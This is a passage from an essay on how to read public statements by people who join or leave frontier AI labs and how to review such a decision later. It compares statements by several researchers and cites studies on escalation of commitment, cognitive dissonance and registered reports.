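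Most applicants are also unsure about facts, such as what the lab has done with earlier safety findings and what the job would involve. The case for writing is stronger here, particularly if the memo includes serious arguments against the conclusion. Liu cites a study by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) in which car experts estimated a car's value after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion influenced them less if they had discussed why it might be wrong. An applicant who hears a lab's estimate of how safe its next model will be could do the same before writing down their own estimate.

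The results for the one-minute pause suggest that some of the benefit of writing comes from not answering at once. An applicant with a week to decide already has much more time than Liu's judges had, so a memo helps only if it has some benefit beyond the delay. The most plausible one is that another person can examine it. If nobody reads the memo, it may add little to a few days of careful thought.

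The reader can also make some of these failures less likely by asking the applicant which three facts matter most, and what they would do if one of those facts were false. This makes it much harder to hide a weak case among details. Asking "Have you considered everything?" encourages the applicant to fill the page and to find a meaning for whatever they put there.

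## How to judge a published statement about joining a lab

A friend who reads a decision memo can question the writer while the writer can still turn down the job, but people who read a joining statement online usually see it after the writer has accepted. By then the writer has a motive for defensive bolstering, so a persuasive statement is weak evidence that they decided well. Readers can still learn a good deal from a statement if they look for a few specific facts and pay less attention to how reasonable the writer sounds.

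### Seven questions to ask

1. When did the author write it? If parts of it date from before the author accepted, or the author discussed working at labs in public before then, the older material is better evidence of how they decided.
2. Whom did the author expect to read it? New colleagues, old colleagues, critics and possible recruits would each like to read something different.
3. Who reviewed it before publication? An employer may have asked for changes, or the author may have softened a criticism in advance.
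4. Which alternatives does the author compare? A specific job or project that the author could really have had counts for much more than "other ways of helping".
5. What is the strongest objection the author states? A critic of the labs should recognise it as their own argument, and it should apply to this particular job.
6. What would make the author leave? The best answers describe something that other people could observe, with a date.
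7. Which interests does the author disclose? These include pay, equity, friends at the company and limits on what the author may say in public.

The questions help readers find the claim that the decision depends on and check whether anybody outside the company could test it. Readers should not add up the answers into a score. Like the balance index, a score would be easy to manipulate, since any author can write one sentence per question. It would also penalise people who have good reasons for privacy.

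### Six joining statements

These six people all published after accepting:

- Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, announced in January 2023 that he was leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, for Anthropic.
- Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, explained a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Carlini studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave.
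- Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described giving up a research post at a large grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.
- Brendan Gregg (2026), in *Why I joined OpenAI*, wrote about moving from the chipmaker Intel to make ChatGPT run more efficiently.
- Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced on X in May 2026 that he had joined Anthropic. The full post appears in VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy announces he's joining Anthropic*.
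- Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House staffer, told readers of his newsletter in June 2026 that he would lead a new policy team at OpenAI. The announcement is Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*.

| Author | Published | Alternatives compared | Strongest objection stated | Would leave if | Interests disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | About a week before starting | None | Anthropic's work on capabilities increases competition between labs | Not stated | Earlier paper with Anthropic, continuing MIRI affiliation |
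| Carlini | Before starting | A new non-profit, a university post | Another big company had just obstructed his research | A review after one year favours something else | Special assurances about his research |
| Carlsmith | About two weeks before starting | Withheld | Anthropic could play an important role in human extinction | He can't write publicly as he wishes, finds better work, or decides he made a mistake | Equity, other AI-related shares, terms on speech |
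| Gregg | After starting | Other AI companies, unnamed | Perhaps few ordinary people really use AI | Not stated | Former colleagues at OpenAI |
| Karpathy | In his first week | None | None | Not stated | None |
| Ball | Before starting | None | The job could limit what he writes | Not stated | Terms on speech, a think-tank fellowship, a forthcoming book |

None of the six gives a salary. Only Carlsmith reports that an employer saw the text before publication. Gregg ends with "no one asked me to write this", which leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI read it first.

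### Short statements and earlier evidence

Karpathy does worst in the table. His post is a few sentences long and gives only two reasons, that the next few years at the frontier will be "especially formative" and that he is excited to return to research. But he had discussed the same choice in detail on a podcast two months earlier, which Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* transcribes.

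The host, Sarah Guo, asked Karpathy why he wasn't working at a frontier lab. He replied that lab employees have a huge financial stake in a technology they expect to change humanity dramatically. He said they also feel pressure to say some things and avoid others, and may have little sway over the company when the stakes are high. But he also said that the labs are opaque, so an outsider's judgment of what is coming will start to drift. He thought the ideal might be to go back and forth between the two. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, quotes a more personal motive from the same interview. Karpathy said he needed to be at the forefront "or I feel extremely nervous".

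The post also doesn't say what the job is. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), Karpathy was to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give the model its core knowledge. In the interview, he had said that lab researchers were automating away their own jobs, and recalled warning colleagues at OpenAI that they would all lose their jobs if they succeeded. Someone who read only the post would not learn of this concern or see its connection to the new job.

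The interview is imperfect evidence of how Karpathy decided, because he may already have been leaning towards a lab. He told Guo that working at one for a while could be a good arrangement, and she joked that he was looking for a job. But he had not yet publicly committed himself, and he gave serious reasons on both sides. His later post drew nearly three million views within an hour, according to Roytburg (2026), *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects*. An author may keep a text short for an audience like that without having thought any less about the decision.

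Gregg's statement is much longer, but he was answering different people, the dozens of attendees at a Linux conference in Tokyo who had asked where he was going after Intel and why. He doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but that doesn't mean he is hiding doubts about it, since many engineers don't think of such a job in those terms. It is fairer to examine his claim of a public benefit, that making AI data centres more efficient is "about saving the planet".

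The obvious objection is that if ChatGPT becomes cheaper to run, OpenAI may run more of it and use as much electricity as before. Karpathy described the same effect in software, where lower costs can increase demand. Gregg doesn't discuss this objection. He does address doubts about whether ordinary people use AI at all, using stories from his hairstylist, an estate agent, a tax accountant and a part-time beekeeper. These stories are relevant, but the conversation with his hairstylist, which proved decisive, took place during a busy period of interviews, the day before he was due to speak with OpenAI's chief executive, so he may already have had a preferred employer.

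Gregg had 26 interviews and meetings with AI companies, so he probably knew the alternatives well. He lists his role, his colleagues and his pay as things to consider, then discusses only the role and the colleagues.

### Carlini's one-year term

Carlini gives the best account of the alternatives. He spent several months choosing between Anthropic and a new security non-profit with several interested funders, and briefly considered a university post. He preferred Anthropic because he could influence models before their release, considers himself better at technical work than at advising others, and could reverse that choice most easily. He could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, but he thought he should give a non-profit or a university two or three years.

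The reasons his statement gives for leaving Google DeepMind are a much shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues, but he wrote the section about what came next specifically for publication. That section contains the comparison that would most interest another applicant, and he wrote it last, after he had already chosen. It may still be an accurate summary of those months.

He also describes checking the company by spending well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. They consistently said that they cared about safety as he did. That is more effort than most applicants make, but everyone he mentions worked there, and he does not report asking former employees or critics. He admits that he received some special treatment and that he doesn't know whether others could get the same assurances, which is useful to anyone tempted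 to copy his decision.

Being able to leave later is a good reason to join only if the person does reconsider. Carlini said he would join for a year and then re-evaluate his priorities, and that he should rethink everything if human-level AI then looked possible within two or three years. That year ended around March 2026, and he evidently stayed on. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, links to a podcast from that month with "Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini" and to a company video in which Carlini appears.

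Carlini does not seem to have published a re-evaluation. He promised only to make one, so he may have done so in private, but readers cannot tell whether he reconsidered or just carried on. Fabien Roger, who moved to Anthropic from the non-profit Redwood Research, did post a short review after a year. An author who wants readers to be able to check that the re-evaluation happened needs to promise to publish it too.

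### Carlsmith's case against his own choice

Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He published his statement on 3 November 2025, a few days after he left.

Carlsmith starts with an objection to the job itself. His task is to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents, in which case better instructions would do little good. He gives this argument some weight, but answers that an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe, as when King Midas got exactly what he wished for, and that the boundary between obeying and disobeying may be unclear. He adds that the instructions could also matter for other risks, such as people using AI to seize power, and he thinks his background suits him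 to the work.

He then considers more general objections to working at Anthropic:

- The company may do more harm than good by accelerating a dangerous race. Carlsmith thinks it does more good in expectation, but is less sure than he would like. He also thinks that it can be right to work at a harmful institution if one's own work there does good.
- People who want to restrain AI development may achieve more from outside the labs. He replies that the world also needs research on making AI safe, and that labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger.
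- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He mostly accepts this as a cost.
- The job may change what he believes as well as what he says. He points out that he published many of his core views before joining, and plans to stay in contact with people who hold different ones.
- His arrival may make the company look more trustworthy than it is. This is partly why he wrote the statement.

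His view of the danger is the hardest part to reconcile with taking the job. He puts a double-digit probability on this technology destroying humanity's entire future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important role in that. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, because others would carry on.

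This statement would score well for integrative complexity, and readers can compare it with years of his earlier writing. But he was writing for people who value caveats and admissions of doubt, so a complex text was the kind most likely to please them.

He showed the statement to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, and doesn't say whether they asked for changes. The published version is so critical that heavy editing seems unlikely. But an AI company may not mind employees warning about its technology. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, notes that sceptics see some of the industry's warnings as a way to make its products seem all-powerful. The reviewers might have objected much more to a complaint about a named executive.

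The most important omission from Carlsmith's statement is the comparison with other work, which the decision most depends on. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do something more valuable elsewhere, and that he won't explain his thinking on this. He adds in a footnote that the most likely reason he would leave is to do better work elsewhere. Ruth's statement would have the same gap if she published her estimate of 7.6 units for joining but not the value of the non-profit job. Carlsmith may have had a good reason for withholding the comparison, since the details could involve other people's plans or private offers.

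He is more open than the other five about what would make him leave. If working at Anthropic stops him from doing the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to go. Outsiders can partly check this by watching what he publishes. His other conditions are harder to observe. He hopes that if he concluded joining was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't say how he would recognise that time, which one reader asked him to explain.

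### What his readers replied

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, one reader described Carlsmith as exceptionally thoughtful and asked for more posts like his. Another ran the post through an automated critic, which gave it a B−, apparently the tool's usual grade.

In the harshest reply, a critic wrote that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of using convoluted reasoning to defend a job he knew was wrong. By the critic's own count, 16 readers had marked that they disagreed with this reply and three that they agreed. Another commenter suggested that Carlsmith judged the objections weaker, and his answers stronger, than the critic did.

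The critic is in effect accusing Carlsmith of defensive bolstering. The accusation is plausible but almost impossible to disprove, because leaving the objections out would have looked like bolstering too. The critic made a better point by naming a specific alternative, which was that Carlsmith could have worked as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator for an international treaty to restrain the labs. To answer that, Carlsmith would have had to give the comparison he had withheld.

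A more productive exchange elsewhere online was about money. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone who helps judge Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that Claude is unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that their social circle and stable, high-status job probably biased them more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The auditors and salespeople who distorted information without realising it support this point. Others disagreed about whether a researcher would be more convincing with or without equity. One without equity might have more credibility with the public, while one with equity could tell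 colleagues that caution would cost everyone in the room money.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real and that refusing equity would do a lot to remove it. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He said he might donate much of it, and he also mentioned financial security, funding his own projects, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking, and give it up later if that seemed right.

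This answer is franker about personal motives than the original statement, and he gave it only because someone asked. A weakness of his plan is that he will reconsider among colleagues who also hold equity. He says a more influential role might change his mind, but he doesn't say how influential it would have to be.

### Two people who left

People who resign also have a decision to defend, so the same questions apply to their statements. The last two questions become what would make the author return and what the author gains or loses by leaving.

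In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, who had led the company's Safeguards Research Team, reproduces a letter he sent to colleagues in February 2026. He praises his colleagues' kindness and intelligence, then writes that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He plans to write, perhaps study poetry, and do more coaching and community work. He doesn't compare these plans with staying, and he doesn't mention money or anything that would bring him back.

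Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The criticism is fair, but Sharma partly explains the gap in a footnote. He had described the pressures in two internal documents, which he says he would like to share but cannot because of confidentiality agreements. Those documents would be better evidence than the letter because he wrote them before he left. He also wrote the letter for people who already knew what he meant, and says he hadn't expected it to spread so widely.

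Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a thread of seven posts, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He gave the main argument for staying in one sentence, saying that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He replied that this gamble would require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and that he was optimistic about agreements between labs to slow down.

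He names no specific decision by either company that outsiders could investigate, and doesn't mention equity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. His most striking factual claim is that senior people express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Readers would normally have to take his word for that, but Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science work, partly confirmed it the next day. Hubinger wrote that people there really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

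Hubinger agreed with only part of the thread. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not accept that the company was acting irresponsibly.

In his reply, he also updates his own joining statement. In 2023 he called Anthropic's strategy reasonable, though he was quite uncertain. He argued that building advanced models could be a gamble worth taking for safety research and influence over other labs, especially if the company limited the harm by not publishing its advances in capabilities. He didn't give a probability of catastrophe or say what would show that the gamble had failed. After more than three years at the company, he said publicly that the central problem remained unsolved. This is some evidence that the job hadn't silenced him, although he leads a safety team and may have more freedom to speak than most employees.

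Carlsmith and Coxon both think that the danger is extreme, that private companies should not be taking this gamble for everyone else, and that the world may need to restrain AI development. But Carlsmith joined a lab to shape how a model behaves, while Coxon left a job in the research that makes models more capable. Their statements are therefore less about whether AI is dangerous than about what one person's work changes, and both give the least detail on that second question. Carlsmith withholds his comparison, and Coxon never estimates what difference his own research made.

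### What readers cannot learn this way

The date of a statement doesn't show when its author did the thinking. Carlini's months of deliberation and Karpathy's interview both came before the texts that announced their decisions. An author with no public record of earlier thinking may have thought just as hard and kept the notes private, so late publication doesn't show that the decision was careless.

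Readers also can't easily tell whether an author is being balanced sincerely or to suit the audience. The most informative caveats are those that make things harder for the author. Carlsmith risked an awkward first few weeks at his new employer by saying publicly that it could help cause human extinction and that he thought its former secret non-disparagement agreements were bad.

Published statements also give a distorted picture of how people choose, because those who decline offers rarely write about it. They have no new job to announce, and may want another offer later. Suppose 1,000 people receive offers and 600 accept. If one in ten of those who accept publishes reasons, and one in fifty of those who decline does, readers will find 60 statements about joining and 8 about declining, a ratio of more than seven to one when the real split was three to two. These rates are invented, but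 any large difference in how often the two groups write would have a similar effect.

Chance also affects which departures become public arguments. Joe Benton had left two weeks earlier and planned to explain why at some point, but Coxon's thread made him want to say more right away (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Huamani reports that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, so one resignation probably influenced how readers saw the others.

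Readers also have positions to defend. Someone who thinks nobody should work at a lab will probably find Carlsmith's answers weak and Coxon's strong, and a lab employee may find the reverse. Readers can test for this by asking whether an objection they made to a joining statement, such as that the author never mentions money, also applies to a departure statement they liked.

### What joining statements are still good for

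A joining statement can record how far the author endorses the company. Without one, people may treat a respected researcher's arrival as approval of everything the company does. Hubinger wrote that he did not endorse everything about Anthropic. Carlsmith was more precise. He wrote that he felt better about working there than at some of its competitors, but was more worried about misalignment than most of its staff seemed to be, and might have pushed harder for regulation. If he later defends the company on one of these points, readers can see that his position has changed and ask why.

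Statements can also disclose the terms on which an employee may speak. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. Ball reports that nobody at OpenAI will approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. The exceptions are confidential plans and matters such as lawsuits, where the law may prevent him from commenting. He says he could not have accepted the job without this independence.

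Other applicants can use these terms in their own negotiations, but the terms don't show how free an employee will feel. Ball expects to adjust his tone to the new role, and stresses that the choice will be his own. Karpathy had said in March of working inside a lab, "They're not going to twist your arm, but you feel the pressure." Readers could compare what Ball wrote about OpenAI before July 2026 with what he writes afterwards, although a change might reflect something he has learned rather than pressure.

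Finally, a detailed statement gives critics specific claims to question. After Carlsmith wrote that he supported efforts to stop any company from imposing such risks, a reader asked why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. He replied that he wanted to think through the condition about public support and might still sign. Another reader picked out his strongest sentences and asked whether Anthropic's policy team agreed with them and, if so, whether it would tell lawmakers, a question nobody could have put to the company based on Karpathy's post.

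## Returning to the decision after joining

When Carlini promised to re-evaluate his move after a year, he was planning a second decision, whether to stay. An employee who arranges in advance to explain that decision is accountable before taking a position on it, which ought to help. But they have already taken a position on joining, and staying makes that position look right. By then they may also own shares in the company and see less of the friends who advised against joining. In the 1989 experiment, people wrote their simplest texts when they had taken a stand and also expected to answer for it, and most employees who review their choice are in much the same position.

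Other people's judgments may make leaving harder. In a Harvard dissertation, Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication, with a total of 2,754 American adults. Among people who had already invested in something, participants rated those who kept investing as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. An employee who leaves after a year may therefore look less capable than one who stays, whatever their reasons.

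### Putting more into a failing choice

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a course of action after learning that it is going badly. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in 1976, Barry Staw had 240 business students play the finance chief of a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for product development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the chosen division an average of about $13 million, while the other three groups gave it about $9 million.

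Fox and Staw's 1979 experiment also used students. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of a later article by Staw, describes them as playing administrators. Those who were insecure in their jobs and faced a sceptical board put the most into a failing policy. A new employee whose friends opposed the move is in a somewhat similar position, but the students had no real job to lose.

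Attempts to repeat the 1976 result have had mixed success. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into divisions that were doing well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no difference (p = .70 for the combination of responsibility and bad results). FORRT's replication atlas entry on Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the 2021 attempt as a failure and a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

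Staw's responsible students also wrote a brief justification of their first choice. In the Polish study, Białek and colleagues left this out because it was not part of Staw's hypothesis and because writing a justification might also make people remember the information better. The writing may therefore have produced some of the original effect. If so, someone who has published a joining statement is closer to Staw's students than to the Polish participants. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the writing alone.

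Escalation is related to the *sunk cost effect*, in which people stick with something because of what they have already put into it. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% of them kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to value what they own. It is less clear that effort alone has this effect. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an early finding that people stuck with choices that had taken more mental work, and a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce it. That is mildly reassuring for employees, since much of what they have put into the job is effort.

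These studies suggest that people sometimes escalate their commitment to a decision, but that the effect is less reliable than its reputation implies. A review takes little effort and can guard against escalation, so it seems worth doing even if the risk is modest.

### What helps people stop

Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation in 1992. After participants learned that their first investment had done badly, the researchers measured how much more they put into it. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise the comparison:

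| Technique | What it involved | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough deliberation | Listing the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No reduction |
| Minimum targets | Setting levels that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy | Reduced it |
| Threat reduction | Easing people's worries about justifying themselves | Reduced it |
| Decisions as a test of ability | Telling people that their decisions reliably show their abilities | No reduction |
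| Process accountability | Telling people that evaluators would judge how they decided | Reduced it |
| Outcome accountability | Telling people that evaluators would judge how well their first investment did | Increased it |

The first row is discouraging for anyone who plans to review a job by listing its advantages and disadvantages again. Minimum targets look more promising because people set them before they need an excuse. The failed replication in 2021 makes the benefit of process accountability more doubtful.

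Pala and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Boulding and others of managers deciding whether to continue with failing new products. Giving managers better information did not help, because they distorted it to justify carrying on. The most effective procedures were committing in advance to a stopping rule set by someone else and handing the later decision to a new person. A stopping rule that managers wrote for themselves was not among the most effective. An applicant who sets their own thresholds should therefore at least have someone else challenge those thresholds, since it's easy to choose ones the lab is almost certain to meet.

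An employee can't hand the decision to stay to somebody else, but can give another person a say in it. Most earlier evidence on having different people make the initial and later decisions came from students. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this separation in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation only under some conditions.

Pala and colleagues had business students write a paragraph in favour of a supermarket's discount strategy, invest up to €1 million in it, learn that it was failing, and then invest again. Students who received no help cut their average investment from about €774,000 to €624,000. Those who received a diagram of how the important factors affected one another cut theirs from €760,000 to €433,000. Those who received a plain list of the factors cut theirs from €747,000 to €489,000, and the difference between the list and the diagram was not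 statistically significant. Even the students with no help reduced their investment after arguing for the strategy in writing, so writing a case for joining doesn't necessarily stop someone from reconsidering later, although these students had spent only a few minutes on their paragraphs.

### Does self-justification explain it?

Staw explained escalation as self-justification. People who have chosen badly feel uncomfortable, and they invest more to show that they were right. His explanation draws on *cognitive dissonance*, the theory that people dislike holding inconsistent thoughts and change one to relieve the discomfort.

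Researchers usually test the theory with an *induced-compliance* experiment, in which people write an essay arguing for something they oppose. If they feel free to refuse, they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their opinions should move towards the essay. Opinions should move less among people who were following an instruction, because they have an excuse.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, two groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and told the other to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other topics for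 the university to look into. The table gives average ratings on nine-point scales, except for the feeling of conflict, which is on a five-point scale.

| | Argued for fees, free to refuse | Argued for fees, told to begin | Wrote on other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
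| How conflicted they felt while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse made no detectable difference to people's opinions (−0.03 of a standard deviation). Arguing for higher fees made people more favourable to them, by 0.26 of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. Those who argued for higher fees also felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those free to refuse, the people who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to higher fees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort moved people towards the position they had argued for.

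A simpler explanation is that people persuade themselves by spending time thinking of arguments for one side. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, and their result does not refute dissonance theory as a whole. Critics pointed out that the students who were told to begin still felt moderately free, so the instruction may not have given them much of an excuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported the expected effect even though their comparison groups felt freer still. They also list about a hundred earlier studies, most with fewer than 25 people per group and none with an analysis plan filed in advance.

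Staw's participants invested money rather than writing against their own opinions, so this failure weakens the self-justification account of escalation only indirectly, but it does affect what a lab employee should watch for. The risk comes from choices the employee feels responsible for if dissonance is the main cause, and from producing one-sided arguments, including ones a manager has asked for, if the main cause is self-persuasion. An employee who has spent a year writing recruitment posts and answering critics may have talked themselves into a more favorable view of the company. They could partly correct for this by writing the best case for leaving before the review, although the effect in the replication was small and nobody has tested this remedy.

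### Fabien Roger's review

Before joining Anthropic, Fabien Roger publicly planned a review of his decision, and the same thread also contains the result. He announced that in a few months he would leave Redwood Research, where he had done almost all his research, for Ethan Perez's safety team at Anthropic. His main reason was that he might do better or more valuable research there. He added that he didn't endorse everything Anthropic did and didn't yet know how well he would work in a different environment.

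He promised to reconsider in February or March of the following year, when he might stay, return to Redwood or go elsewhere. He would then write an internal and a public account of his views. He also linked to a market on the question at Manifold, a site where people bet on future events.

Some readers worried about what the job would do to his judgment. One called the move a mistake and advised him to at least get rid of any Anthropic equity. Another asked him to watch for large effects on his own thinking and other people's, and to record them as an aircraft's black box would.

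The most useful reply came from a commenter who asked Roger what he would weigh in February or March, and suggested he list it in advance. Roger answered that the main question was whether his research would be better or have more impact. He would also consider indirect effects, such as helping Anthropic gain influence rather than another organisation, though he couldn't say whether that would be good or bad. He would weigh personal matters other than money too. He wasn't comfortable saying more in public, but had shared a long document with some people he trusted.

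The commenter then asked what better safety research would look like. Unless Roger recorded an answer, his idea of good research might drift towards whatever Anthropic does, and he might later be unsure what he had believed before he joined. The commenter accepted that some of the change could be real learning, and that the private document might already answer the question.

Roger gave his promised review in what he called a slightly late update. He wrote that he was in the middle of projects that would be hard to do outside Anthropic, and that he would push them for at least two to four more months before reconsidering. He may have been swayed by the effort he had already spent, which is a sunk cost. But continuing could also have been a sound choice, because a half-finished project needs less further work than a new one. He didn't say in the update how close the projects were to completion,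 so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

His retrospective came a year after the move. He intended to stay for now, but also to work more closely with two researchers he knew from Redwood, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. He described his output over the year as relatively low, largely because he had not found projects with good enough core ideas. He then named his largest misjudgment in each direction:

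- He had most underestimated the value of data inside the company, especially records of how hundreds of employees use coding agents, and data from training large models.
- He had most overestimated how much easier a company would make experiments that outsiders could also do. It had not helped his own projects much, though he noted that other people's experience differed.

He also thought that private access to the most advanced models was overrated for the research he most wanted to do, partly because freely available models were not far behind. Working at the company had taught him about practical obstacles and helped him understand why its leaders disagreed with him. He wrote that outsiders could learn much of this by talking to employees regularly, although confidentiality makes such conversations harder.

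Readers can check from the public record that Roger reviewed his decision, that the review was late, and that he was fairly critical of his main reason for joining. The record is also some evidence that his views didn't simply drift towards his employer's, because he still preferred Redwood's way of thinking about the future to forecasts based on the present situation at AI companies. He also volunteered that his output was low, which someone who only wanted to defend the move probably wouldn't have done.

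But his original estimates were private, so readers have to take his word for what he over- and underestimated. He never published a standard for good research, and his remark that core ideas matter most appeared only after the year was over. The retrospective doesn't return to whether helping Anthropic gain influence was good or bad. If he showed the retrospective to the friends who had the long document, they could check some of this by comparing the two.

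### The comparison with registered reports

The commenter borrowed an idea from science. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the researchers' question and methods before they collect data, and agrees to publish the article whatever they find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap probably exists because many registered reports re-test doubtful findings, but it is too large to ignore.

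The induced-compliance replication was a registered report. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect at 0.81 of a standard deviation, and the experiment the team adapted, with ten people per group, had found 2.40. Because the team had to name its main comparisons in advance, it couldn't present the 0.26 difference as a success and leave out the comparison that failed. The plan also excluded any laboratory that lost at least 25% of its participants. One lost 55%, so the team didn't use that laboratory's data from 153 people. An employee should likewise settle where to put their threshold before the result arrives.

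The comparison with registered reports is imperfect. Scientists with a registered report get published whatever they find, while an employee who decides to leave may lose pay, shares and friends. No journal can hold the employee to the plan. The employee also lacks the thousands of participants and the control group that Vaidis and colleagues had.

People should sometimes change their standards after learning what the work is like. Registered reports offer a partial solution, because researchers may add unplanned analyses as long as they label them. An employee can do the same by writing "I decided this after joining" beside each new criterion.

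### How to carry out the review

The applicant should plan the review before accepting, as part of the decision memo. It needs four things:

1. **A date.** A year after starting is reasonable for most jobs. If the first shares arrive on that anniversary, as they do at many companies, the review should come a few weeks later, so that a large payment isn't a reason to wait.
2. **Two or three observations with thresholds.** Each should say what the employee will look for, by when, and what they will do if it doesn't happen. Somebody else should say whether the threshold is too easy.
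3. **A reader who holds the original.** Umphres suggests that people grow more confident in their earlier judgments because they forget the evidence against them. The employee should write down what they remember expecting before the reader sends back the memo, then compare the two.
4. **A question asked afresh.** "Would I accept this offer today?" treats staying as a choice that needs reasons of its own. The offer is the job as it has turned out, and the comparison is with the best alternative now available.

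The fresh question leaves out the months already spent, but it should include any real drawback of moving, such as the time needed to become useful somewhere else. Answering no doesn't always mean resigning, since the employee might change teams or renegotiate the role first.

As with the original memo, the reader should ask about the reasoning and keep any preference private, and the employee should write before telling anyone at the company that they plan to stay. Someone who turned a lab down can use the same procedure.

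Thresholds can also stop people from leaving too soon. A bad month or a colleague's dramatic resignation may feel decisive at the time, but the employee can check the memo to see whether it involves anything they had said would matter.

### Ruth's review, filled in

Suppose Ruth joined the lab after forecasting a 70% chance of access to unreleased models by 30 September 2027. Her memo defined access as at least two weeks with a model before its release, and a former supervisor kept a copy. She does the review on 15 October.

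| Observation | Forecast | If it fails | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by 30 September | 70% | Plan to leave unless the lab gives a written promise with a date | No: one model, four days before release | 0.98 |
| The team publishes a result critical of the company's models | 60% | Find out who stopped it | Yes | 0.32 |
| The manager who made the offer still leads the team | 80% | Ask the successor to confirm the terms | Yes | 0.08 |

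Her average score is 0.46, slightly better than the 0.50 she would have got by writing 50% every time, but that means little with only three forecasts. The missed forecast doesn't show that joining was a mistake, but she had agreed in advance what she would do if it missed.

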